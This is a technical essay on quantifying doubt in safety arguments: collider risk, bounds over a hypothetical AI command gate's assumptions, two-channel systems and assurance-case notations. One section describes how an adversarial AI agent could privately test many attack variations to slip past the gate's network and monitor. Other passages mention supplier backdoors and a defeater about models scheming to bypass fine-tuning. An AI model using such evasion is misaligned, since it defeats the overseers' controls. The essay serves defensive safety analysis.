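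At that point, a smaller figure in the report makes no difference to the total risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist at the European laboratory CERN, spoke of a probability below 10^-40 that its new collider would cause a black-hole disaster. Even with that figure, the same doubts about the argument would leave the total risk at one in a million.

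### The collider argument

CERN was about to start the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) when Ord and colleagues wrote their paper. Critics feared that its collisions might create a black hole or some other object that would destroy the Earth. The main argument for its safety was that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years, many at higher energies, and the Earth, the Moon and the stars are still there.

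Ord and colleagues estimated how often scientific arguments are flawed, starting with retractions. Journals had retracted only about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, but a statistical model suggested the rate would have been 1 to 10 in 1,000 if every journal had faced as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The researchers also noted that hospital staff get roughly 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them, and guessed that scientists might make a mistake in 1 in 1,000 simple calculations.

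Small chances of error add up in a long argument. A safety analysis for RHIC, an earlier collider in the United States, used about 30 steps to conclude that the yearly risk of one kind of disaster was below two in a billion. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%, which is more than a million times the two-in-a-billion limit.

The RHIC safety argument had a gap. People can only live on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, five years after the collider started running. Their corrected estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion per year, so the collider still looked safe. The formula needs P(X if not A) as well as P(not A) because a flawed argument can have a true conclusion.

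Ord and colleagues distinguish errors in the theory, the model and the calculations. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because of an error in the theory: the physics of the time did not include radioactivity. The 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because of an error in the model, which left out a reaction that the designers' theory could have described. In the gate example, the hardness assumption is part of the theory, the assumption of exact arithmetic is part of the model, and the solver does the calculations.

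Ord and colleagues calculated how low the LHC's risk would have to be to keep the expected number of deaths below 1,000. With 6.5 billion people on Earth, the probability that the safety argument is flawed, multiplied by the probability of disaster if it is flawed, would have to be below about 1.5 × 10^-7. Even if only 1 in 10,000 such arguments were flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues thought that nobody had justified a figure that low, and wanted further analysis before CERN relied on its safety report.

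Mangano objected strongly when Ord presented the argument in Oxford in July 2008. According to Reason's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung*, Mangano said that he could apply a 1-in-1,000 chance of error "to everything". Ord replied that the analysis was only for experiments that threaten humanity's survival. This explains when the calculation is worth doing, but not what number to use for the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed.

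P(X if not A) should be roughly the probability a sensible person would have given X without the argument. Suppose someone calculates that Bob has a one in 100 million chance of winning a lottery. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* points out that a mistake in the reasoning is no reason to raise that estimate, because the lottery is as likely to be rigged against Bob as for him. Similarly, Ord and colleagues say nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but not dropping it seems just as likely to do so.

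The disagreement about the LHC was therefore mostly about how dangerous a new collider would seem to someone who had never heard the safety argument. The safety case also combined several arguments. In 2008 Mangano and Steven Giddings argued that black holes would decay quickly, that any stable ones would probably keep an electric charge, and that if both claims were wrong, black holes dangerous to the Earth would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues praised this structure because each part covers some of the cases in which the previous one fails. Ord's overall estimate, which Reason added in a correction, was between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. The LHC has since run without a disaster, but everyone's estimates made that outcome likely.

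Ord and colleagues also applied the argument to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and people should take a report's estimate of one in a billion at face value, the 10% chance that they were right would raise the estimate to about one in 10 million.

### Adding up the gate's conditions

The gate's guarantee has three conditions, and each can fail separately. Harm can happen while all three hold or while at least one has failed. The chance of harm with at least one failure is no more than the sum of the chances for the individual conditions. (The sum may be too high, because it counts a case with two failures twice.) Therefore

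P(harm) ≤ P(harm and all conditions hold) + Σ P(condition i fails) × P(harm if condition i fails)

where Σ means adding up over all the conditions. The bound is valid even if the conditions tend to fail together. The proof limits only the first term.

The numbers in this example are invented. Harm means that, within a year, the gate carries out a command that the safety property S forbids. Suppose the engineers extend their proof to allow for lucky guesses at a signature, and show that if all the conditions hold, the chance of harm is at most 10^-6. Their doubts about the conditions are as follows:

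| Condition | Chance that it fails | Chance of harm if it fails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (signature) | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.002 |
| A2 (solver) | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.0005 |
| A3 (numerics) | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.0005 |

The chance of harm is high if the solver was wrong, because the gate might ignore both checks. It is low if the numerics fail, because rounding would probably affect few commands, and an approver would still have to sign one of those. If the signature assumption is false, harm would still require someone to find the fast algorithm and use it against this company.

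The products and the proved bound add up to about 0.003, which is about 3,000 times the proved bound alone. Proving a bound of 10^-9 instead of 10^-6 would reduce the total by only about one part in 3,000.

The signature is the best condition to strengthen, although the numerics are more likely to fail. The company could require a second signature under an unrelated scheme. If that scheme also had a 0.02 chance of failing, independently of the first, the chance of both failing would be 0.0004, and the total would drop to about 0.001. Removing all doubt about either the solver or the numerics would lower it only to 0.0025.

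The engineers may also have missed a condition. If they think there is a 1% chance of this, and a 10% chance of harm in that case, they should add another 0.001 to the risk, which is more than either the solver or the numerics adds on its own.

Safety engineers have sometimes tried to cover such doubts with a margin. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes an expert who is 99% confident that a system fails less than once in 100,000 demands, and who therefore treats "less than once in 1,000" as certain. This margin doesn't cover the remaining 1% of doubt. If the system always failed in that case, the overall chance of failure would be about 0.01, ten times the one-in-1,000 limit. To justify that limit this way, the expert would have to be more than 99.9% confident of the stronger claim.

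### When the agent looks for the flaw

The products in the table assume that harm happens by accident. Suppose rounding lets one in 100,000 variations of a catalogued attack past the gate's network. If 1,000 approved commands a year happen to be such variations, the chance that at least one gets through is about 1%. But an agent with a copy of the network could privately test 500,000 variations and would have a better than 99% chance of finding one that gets through. It would then only have to persuade an approver to sign it.

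If an adversary finds and exploits every flaw that exists, the chance of harm given a failure is 1 for every condition. The total is then 0.02 + 0.001 + 0.05, or about 0.07. The best repair also changes:

| Condition the engineers fully discharge | Total if failures cause harm by chance | Total if an adversary exploits every flaw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0030 | 0.071 |
| A1 (signature) | 0.0010 | 0.051 |
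| A2 (solver) | 0.0025 | 0.070 |
| A3 (numerics) | 0.0025 | 0.021 |

In ordinary use, a condition adds little risk if its flaws rarely matter. When an adversary searches for commands that trigger a flaw, only the chance that the flaw exists counts. The numerics' contribution rises a hundredfold because the first table discounts it the most, while the solver's only doubles. A proved bound on the network's rounding error remains useful against an adversary, but tests showing that rounding rarely matters on typical commands lose most of their value.

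Setting the chance that an unmet condition leads to harm at 1 assumes the worst case, because the agent may not find the flaw. The company can make the flaw harder to find by keeping the network's weights secret and suspending the agent after a few flagged commands. These measures reduce the harm if a condition fails, but they don't make any condition more likely to hold.

An adversary can also make a condition more likely to fail. The 0.05 for the numerics might be reasonable for a network the company trained itself, but it would be far too low for one from a supplier who could build in a rounding backdoor. The same applies if the AI agent helped write the gate or its proof.

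### A second channel that may be perfect

Many safety systems have two channels, either of which can prevent an accident. If each fails on 1 in 1,000 demands (occasions when the system has to act), both will fail together on one in a million only if their failures are independent. Experiments with separately written programs have shown that failures usually aren't independent, because some demands are hard for both programs.

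Littlewood and Rushby (2011), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, showed that multiplication is justified if one channel is simple enough that it might be perfect, meaning that it never fails in a way that matters. Let p_A be the chance that channel A fails on a random demand, and p_B the chance that channel B is imperfect. Then

P(both channels fail on a random demand) ≤ p_A × p_B

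The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume pessimistically that an imperfect B fails whenever A does, so it doesn't matter how hard a particular demand is for B, and whether B is perfect doesn't vary between demands. If p_A is known, learning that B is imperfect doesn't change the probability that A fails on a given demand, so the probability of system failure under this assumption is p_A times the probability that B is imperfect.

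The idea came from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its main protection system had about 100,000 lines of code, and its backup was simple and did not depend on software. Bishop and colleagues recount that experts could not agree that the main system failed on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands. Regulators accepted 1 in 1,000 instead, partly because they could expect greater reliability from the backup. Testing can support that figure, since passing 4,602 tests without a failure gives 99% confidence that a system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands, provided that the tests represent real use and detect every failure.

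A proof is evidence that B is perfect, but the specification may be wrong. In the gate example, the gate could be channel B. It is imperfect if A1, A2 or A3 is false, and the chance of that is at most 0.071, again ignoring lucky guesses and missing conditions. The figure is the same as in the adversarial case because both calculations assume that any flaw leads to failure. If the company adds a separate monitor that misses 1 in 1,000 forbidden commands, the chance that such a command gets past both is at most 0.000071, or about 1 in 14,000.

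Shared tools can break the independence this needs. Suppose the monitor and the gate use the same list of high-impact commands. If the list omits a command, both will let it through, so an error in the gate makes an error in the monitor more likely. The same can happen if they share a signature library, a neural network or a compiler. Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a term C, the chance of a flaw that disables both channels:

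P(system fails on a random demand) ≤ C + P_A × P_B

Here P_A and P_B are the assessors' overall estimates for the two channels. If C is 0.001 for the gate and its monitor, the bound rises about 15-fold, from 0.000071 to about 0.00107. Littlewood and Rushby's example uses 10^-5 for C, 10^-3 for P_A and 10^-2 for P_B, which gives 2 × 10^-5. British nuclear guidance recommends claiming no less than 10^-5 for common causes, so even two excellent channels would not justify a much lower total.

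An Airbus A340 had a failure of this kind over Europe in February 2005, when two of its engines ran out of fuel although there was plenty in other tanks. The computer in charge of moving the fuel generated the right commands but could not send them. A separate unit monitored the fuel levels, but the warning system ignored its low-fuel alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. The designers had misjudged how to tell whether a fuel computer was working properly, and this mistake disabled the backup as well.

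Assessors' doubts about the two channels can be linked even when the channels share nothing. If A fails in testing, they may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements for both. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues point out in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand* that the product bound does not remove this dependence. One solution is to multiply the two claimed bounds and add the two doubts. An assessor who is 95% confident that p_A is below 10^-4, and 90% confident that p_B is too, can be at least 85% confident that the system fails on fewer than one in 100 million demands.

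The product also depends on demands arriving at random. The monitor's miss rate of 1 in 1,000 applies to ordinary forbidden commands. An agent that can choose its commands will look for ones the monitor misses, and if it finds them reliably, p_A approaches 1 and the bound returns to 0.071. The false Collatz disproof got past two Lean checkers in much the same way. A second channel therefore helps most against an adversarial agent if the agent can't practise on it.

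### Whether a conjecture can have a probability

The 0.02 for the signature assumption can only be a measure of how strongly someone doubts it, not a frequency, because the assumption is either true or false. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, gives the example of the 10^100th digit of π. Most people would assign a probability of about 1/10 to each possible value, although the digit isn't random and nobody has proved that all digits are equally common in π.

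Such probabilities conflict with a common version of Bayesian theory, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief. Corfield (2001) explains that many Bayesians want people to be equally confident of logically equivalent statements. But every theorem is logically equivalent to "0 = 0", so people would have to be certain of a theorem before anyone had proved it. Corfield argues that some forms of Bayesianism can accommodate mathematical reasoning. Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is a later attempt. A computer revises its probabilities for mathematical statements as it does more calculation, and no efficient betting strategy can win unlimited money from them while risking only a limited amount. This guarantee is about the long run, so the gate's engineers can't use it to determine whether 0.02 is right for one assumption today.

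Betting can at least give the number a practical meaning. An engineer whose doubt is 0.02 should be willing to pay up to 2 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the assumption is false. But in practice the ticket would pay only if someone published an attack, so its price would reflect the chance of that happening by a certain date. For a hardness assumption, this is close to what the company needs to know, although an attacker might keep an attack secret. For a conjecture such as GRH, the chance of a published counterexample by that date can be much lower than the chance that the conjecture is false, because a counterexample could go unfound for centuries.

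Expert belief is usually too vague to provide a number. Gowers (2023) describes mathematicians as extremely confident that Goldbach's conjecture (every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) is true, and "quietly confident" about the Riemann hypothesis. Their belief about the Riemann hypothesis has since proved correct, but a single success can't show whether quiet confidence should mean 90% or 99%. The statistician Briggs argues that the probability of such a conjecture may be high without being a number, unless someone adds a premise such as "high means at least 90%".

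A track record would be better evidence, but it is hard to decide which cases to count. GRH turned out to be true, while the polynomial Hirsch conjecture and the assumptions behind SIKE and HAWK failed. These cases are well known because their outcomes were dramatic, so their failure rate of three in four would be a very poor estimate for the next assumption.

Base rates for flawed proofs have the same problem. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport went through 51 reviews by George Bergman, a mathematician who read papers unusually carefully, and judged that a third of the papers contained a serious error. That is at least 30 times the adjusted retraction rate that Ord and colleagues used. Bernstein's *Proof errors* lists mistakes in published proofs and now includes Axiom Math's counterexamples to more than 30 claims about finite simple groups. The list shows that such errors still occur,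 but we can't calculate a rate from it without knowing the number of correct proofs. None of these figures applies directly to a machine-checked proof, which is much less likely to contain a faulty step.

### The objection that the numbers are invented

Invented numbers can make a guess look like a measurement. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed 67 estimates of the risk of global catastrophes in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*. In one case, two analyses of laboratory influenza research used the same simple model, but their results differed by a factor of more than ten million. The reviewers gave individual judgement their lowest mark for handling uncertainty, though they thought careful methods of combining expert opinions could do better.

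A company that quotes only the proved 10^-6 is in effect setting every other term to zero. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares warnings about AI with those that engineers gave before the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. It argues that risk managers often have to use imprecise and disputed probabilities, because doing nothing until better ones are available is also a choice.

The engineers can check which conclusions depend on their guesses. If every failure chance in the first table were three times too high or too low, the total would be between about 0.001 and 0.009. Even the lowest total is about 1,000 times the proved figure of 10^-6, so the proved figure would be a misleading estimate of the risk either way. The choice of repair depends more on the guesses. If the chance of harm from a numerical failure were 0.05 instead of 0.01, the numerics would contribute 0.0025, more than the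 signature, even without an adversary. The engineers should find out how often rounding changes the network's verdict on real commands before adding a second signature scheme.

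## How a safety case records and defends its assumptions

Engineers can estimate how likely a condition is to fail only if someone has written it down. They usually draw a safety case as a diagram, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. The common notations for these diagrams have a place for assumptions.

### Assumptions in a diagram

In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), every claim is a goal. A strategy explains how smaller goals support a larger one, and a solution is a piece of evidence. Context, justification and assumption nodes hang off the side. In the gate example, the part of the diagram that cites the solver's proof might look like this:

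- **Goal G1:** the gate program never carries out a high-impact command if the signature check failed or the network raised a flag.
- **Context C1:** version 3 of the gate program and its current list of high-impact commands.
- **Strategy St1:** consider every query that the verification tool generated from the program.
- **Justification J1:** a run that broke G1 would give at least one query a solution, so if no query has a solution, no run breaks G1.
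- **Assumption A2:** every "unsatisfiable" on which the gate's proof relies was correct.
- **Goal G2:** the solver answered "unsatisfiable" to every query.
- **Solution Sn1:** the solver's log, with its version number and a copy of each query.

This fragment depends on two conditions, but only one has an assumption node. The other is that the tool translated the program into queries correctly, and J1 is true only if it did. A reviewer who read only the assumption nodes would miss this condition, which the known bugs in Verus's translation violated.

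The argument stops at an assumption node because nothing beneath the node supports it. If the engineers later check a certificate for every query, they can turn A2 into a goal and put the checker's log under it, but they then need a new assumption node about the checker.

Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, point out that Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) leaves it to expert judgement how an assumption affects the goals above it. They propose reading a goal G1 that rests on assumption A2 as "G1, given A2", and carrying that condition up to every higher goal until someone combines it with an assessment of A2 itself. The diagram would then show which assumptions each goal depends on, roughly as Lean lists the axioms a proof depends on.

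The other common notation is Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), which Lee and colleagues use for AI. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a stricter form, Assurance 2.0, in which a step can have a side-claim stating the conditions under which the step is valid. A proof enters the diagram as evidence, in two steps. The log first establishes the "measured" claim that the solver returned "unsatisfiable" for every query. From this the engineers infer the "useful" claim that the gate acts on both checks. A2 and the correctness of the translation belong in the side-claim of the second step. A side-claim is logically just another premise, but its position shows reviewers where to look for doubts.

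### Assurance 2.0 and its defeaters

In Assurance 2.0, the subclaims and side-claim of each step should logically entail the claim above them. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that if they merely "strongly suggest" it, the step is either a fallacy or missing a subclaim, and the gap may hide a safety flaw. Suppose the gate's engineers argued that the solver's answers are right because it solved 10,000 test problems correctly. To make this step deductive, they would have to add that any bug affecting the gate's queries would also have affected the tests. Writing this assumption down makes it easy to see that it is doubtful. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) tell engineers in *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* to flag any non-deductive step they can't avoid and take special care over it.

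A safety case can rest on uncertain premises, but Bloomfield and Rushby want it to be "indefeasible", meaning that its developers have looked for doubts so thoroughly that they are confident none remains that would change the decision.

A defeater is a specific reason why a step in the argument might be wrong. Once someone attaches a defeater to a claim, that claim counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it. If the engineers refute the defeater, the claim counts as supported again, and they can keep the refutation on file for later reviewers who have the same doubt. If the defeater is true, they have to change the argument or the system, unless the flaw is small enough to accept as a residual doubt. A true defeater usually makes a claim unsupported rather than false, just as a false condition in a safety theorem doesn't show that the system is unsafe.

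*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) limits which doubts engineers may accept in this way. A doubt can be residual only if it poses no significant risk by itself, and the number of such minor doubts must also be limited, so 10 might be acceptable where 100 would not. In the gate's proof, one certificate with an unchecked step might count as a minor doubt. If half the certificates had such steps, the engineers would again have to trust the solver.

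These rules give different results for the gate's three conditions. The obvious defeater for A2 is that one of the hundreds of soundness bugs fuzzers have found in solvers may have affected the gate's queries. Having a verified checker accept a certificate for every query refutes this defeater, regardless of how many bugs the solver has.

The defeater for A3 is that rounding may push the network's score for a variation on a catalogued attack just below the threshold when exact arithmetic would put it just above. The engineers can answer this by proving that, for their number format and hardware, the network's rounding error is smaller than its margin on every input the robustness proof covers. If the margin is too small around some attacks, they have to retrain the network or drop those attacks from the claim.

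A1 is the hardest assumption to defend. Its defeater is that someone may find a fast algorithm for the problem behind the signatures, and the engineers can't refute this because nobody knows how to prove that such a problem is hard. If an AI-assisted search like the one that broke HAWK found nothing, that would reduce the doubt but not remove it. With the invented figures used earlier, A1 adds 0.002 to the yearly risk, 2,000 times the bound the engineers proved, so they could hardly call it negligible. They would have to change the system, for example by requiring a second signature under an unrelated scheme, and then argue that the remaining doubt is small enough.

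### Weighing the evidence

People may be confident in a claim only because they believed it before they saw any evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want assessors to ask how much the evidence adds. One of the measures they recommend comes from Good and Turing's codebreaking in the Second World War. It compares how likely the evidence E would be if the claim C were true with how likely it would be if C were false:

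log (P(E if C) / P(E if not C))

With base-10 logarithms, a score of 0 means the evidence has no bearing on the claim, and a score of 2 means the evidence is 100 times as likely if the claim is true.

Suppose the engineers test A3 by running the network on 10,000 random variations of catalogued attacks, once in ordinary arithmetic and once in very precise arithmetic, and the verdicts always agree. This result is practically certain if A3 is true, but they would also get it about 90% of the time if A3 failed for one variation in 100,000, so the score is only 0.04. Even 100,000 tests would score only 0.43. A proved rounding bound would score 2 if engineers could complete the proof for half of the networks that satisfy A3 and would wrongly think they had completed it for 1 in 200 of those that don't.

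Evidence can also be about the wrong thing. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Force counted bullet holes in returning planes and found 1.73 per square foot in the fuselage but only 1.11 in the engines. The statistician Abraham Wald saw that the engines needed more armour, even though the fuselage had more holes, because the data covered only planes that had survived. Bloomfield and Rushby use the story to explain why they separate what engineers measured from what they infer. A short list of known bugs in a solver can mislead in the same way, because it contains only the bugs that somebody found.

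### A trial on a cyber-misuse case

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to an existing template for arguing that an AI system cannot cause serious harm through cyberattacks. It focuses on one part of the template, the claim that the developer would detect a new type of attack and take the system offline within seven days. This claim has three subclaims: monitoring detects the attack within one day, the developer revises the safety case within five days, and the system goes offline within one more day.

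The calculation needed seven judgements: one about the evidence for each subclaim, one about the side-claim attached to each, and one about whether the three activities would follow each other without delay. Barrett and colleagues assumed values for illustration, such as 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 for the three pieces of evidence. Multiplying all seven gave a confidence of about 0.2. Adding up the doubts, which is more cautious, gave 0. To reach 95% by either method, every judgement would need a confidence of about 99.3%, even though the fragment is only a small part of a full safety case.

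Barrett and colleagues made up the inputs behind the 0.2, so it isn't an estimate about any real system. To find a way to get real inputs, they gave 50 copies of a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, expert roles such as economist or policy analyst, and had them make forecasts and revise them over up to five rounds. On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the panel's probabilities were better calibrated than the site's own. Of eight defeaters in the cyber template, the panel rated seven between 62% and 73% likely to be true. It rated the eighth, that models might scheme and bypass fine-tuning, 19% likely.

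Repeated runs gave similar figures, which Barrett and colleagues count as an advantage over human experts. But runs of the same model share its mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that a figure is right. Nobody knows the true answers for these defeaters, and seven similar figures may mean that the model found the defeaters about equally plausible when it read them.

The template relies on monitoring after release because nobody can test a model for attacks that nobody has thought of. If the monitoring is in doubt, an assessor has to estimate the harm from those unknown attacks. The template has no convincing way to estimate this harm, which is one of the most important risks.

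Barrett and colleagues still recommend this kind of assessment, because producing the numbers improves the safety case even if the numbers are poor. They also call for common guidelines and for outside "red-teamers" to look for flaws in the argument. They mention an external review of a missile defence system that uncovered a risk of accidental launch, partly because the reviewers weren't trying to confirm that the system was safe.

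### Whether confidence should be a number

Most practitioners seem to distrust such calculations. Barrett and colleagues report that of the 19 people interviewed for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024), 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and one had a positive view.

Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway tested 12 published methods for calculating confidence in a safety case. They changed the numbers in the inventors' own examples and got implausible results from every method. In one example, lowering confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 85% to 0.01% reduced confidence that the system was safe only from 89.5% to 86.4%. Graydon and Holloway concluded that nobody should rely on such methods to approve a critical system until researchers have tested them more thoroughly.

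Bloomfield and Rushby reply that nobody should calculate anything until the argument has passed a logical review, which would reject a hazard list that almost certainly has gaps. They have, however, stopped recommending for general use the two methods that Barrett and colleagues tried. Those methods take little account of how an argument works, and they penalise thoroughness, since every extra subclaim lowers the result. The new approach uses a different formula for each way in which subclaims can support a claim. With three subclaims at 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8, the results are:

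| How the subclaims relate | Confidence in the main claim |
|---|---|
| All needed, with no assumption about independence | 0.55 |
| All needed and independent | 0.61 |
| Each builds on the one before | 0.76 |
| Each covers an equal, separate share of the risk | 0.85 |
| They all address the same doubts | 0.90 |
| They address doubts independently | 0.997 |

(The third row also uses the confidence in each later subclaim if the earlier ones hold, 0.89 and 0.95.)

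An assessor who picks the wrong row can therefore reduce a doubt of 45% to 0.3% without any new evidence. The choice of row is an assumption that the safety case has to defend. In the cyber example, Bloomfield and Rushby found that multiplication was the right method because each activity depends on the one before, so the low result came from the assumed inputs rather than the formula.

The new formulas can still give odd results. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and a separate analysis gives 90%. Together they give 99.5%, which the assessor multiplies by 90% confidence that the two are sufficiently independent. The result is about 89.6%, lower than the 95% from testing alone. This happens because the formula counts no support at all if independence fails, although the tests would be as good as before.

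Herd and colleagues instead use subjective logic, in which each assessment consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With r observations for a claim and s against it, belief is r/(r + s + 2), disbelief is s/(r + s + 2), and the rest is uncertainty. After eight successful tests and no failures, belief is 0.8 and uncertainty 0.2. After 50 successes and 50 failures, belief and disbelief are both 0.49. This method distinguishes evenly balanced evidence from no evidence, whereas a single probability near 50% could mean either.

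Each inference in the argument also has its own uncertainty. In Herd and colleagues' example, total confidence in every piece of evidence gives a belief of only 0.86 in the main claim, because none of the inferences is fully certain. They admit that their formulas for combining evidence assume independent sources, which real cases often lack, and that experts have to supply more judgements as the argument grows.

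A simpler alternative is to count defeaters. If an argument has ten defeaters and the engineers have resolved seven, they write 7|10. But an engineer could add five trivial defeaters, resolve them and report 12|15 while the same three serious ones are still open.

Confidence expressed in words can also be misread. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, American officials interpreted the assessment that it had a "fair chance" in different ways, which contributed to a major strategic failure. Regulators also sometimes need a numerical level of confidence for a further calculation. Testing alone can't show that an airliner's software fails less than once in a billion hours, because the tests would take about 115,000 years. If all that is known about a system is that it has run for n hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is only about 50%. But if assessors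 were already 95% confident that it had no critical faults, they can expect about 10n more hours without a critical failure. They can then approve the first few aircraft for a few months and extend the approval as experience accumulates.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Bloomfield and Rushby want numbers mainly for comparing arguments and deciding where more work would help, which requires much less accuracy than deciding whether to approve a system. A regulator shouldn't treat a safety case's 95% score as grounds for approving the gate, but the gate's engineers can reasonably use rough figures to decide which defeater to investigate first.

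### Conditions that can change

A refuted defeater can become true later. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) propose a standard record for each defeater. The record states how the defeater was found, which version of the system it concerns, what the engineers did about it, what risk remains and what should prompt them to reassess it. They derived 16 criteria for the cards from 46 papers and tried them on two cases, but have not yet tested them with users.

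None of the 16 criteria requires a named person to act when something changes. For the gate, a more complete record might be:

| Condition | Owner | Trigger for review | Fallback | Check while running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (signature) | Head of cryptography | An attack on this scheme or a related one | Second signature under an unrelated scheme | None that would reveal a secret attack |
| A2 (solver) | Verification engineer | New gate code, or a bug in the checker | Last version with a valid proof | Confirm that the running program is the verified one |
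| A3 (numerics) | Machine-learning engineer | New weights, number format, software or hardware | Second approver for every high-impact command | Refuse commands whose score is too close to the threshold |

The Ethereum Foundation acted as the owner of an assumption when it changed its security rules within about six weeks of the first refutations of proximity-gap conjectures. With soundcalc, it can reassess every system when the next result appears.

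A trigger should be specific enough that people know when to act. The Patriot project office warned about "very long run times", which was too vague. An instruction to restart the computer every eight hours would have been clear. For Ariane 5, the trigger should have been the decision to reuse the navigation software on a rocket with a different flight path.

AI systems make triggers harder to define. Lee and colleagues note that many applications depend on a model that another company maintains and may change without notice. Each time the gate starts, its engineers can compare the network's file with the one they verified. A company that can only use a model through its supplier's servers can't do this, so it needs a promise from the supplier or regular tests of its own. Gohar and colleagues add that automatic monitoring usually works only for triggers that someone specified in advance.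 A review at fixed intervals gives people a chance to notice triggers that nobody specified.

A fallback is most useful if it is already running when an assumption fails. Google and Cloudflare, for example, paired SIKE with an older key exchange. If they had added the older exchange only after an attack on SIKE appeared, anyone who had recorded the earlier traffic could have read it.

A run-time check can replace assumption A3. The gate calculates the network's score for each command in interval arithmetic and refuses the command if any part of the resulting range reaches the threshold. The engineers then don't need to show in advance that rounding never matters, but the gate will refuse some harmless commands.

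A monitor works only under certain conditions. The Airbus A340 that ran two engines dry had a working fuel monitor, but the warning system discarded its alarm. In the cyber case, Barrett and colleagues list as defeaters that attacks may go unnoticed for a long time and that a developer under pressure may not follow its own shutdown procedure. Someone who broke the gate's signature scheme would have good reason to keep quiet, and the forged approvals would look exactly like real ones. The company therefore can't wait for a trigger before adding the second signature.
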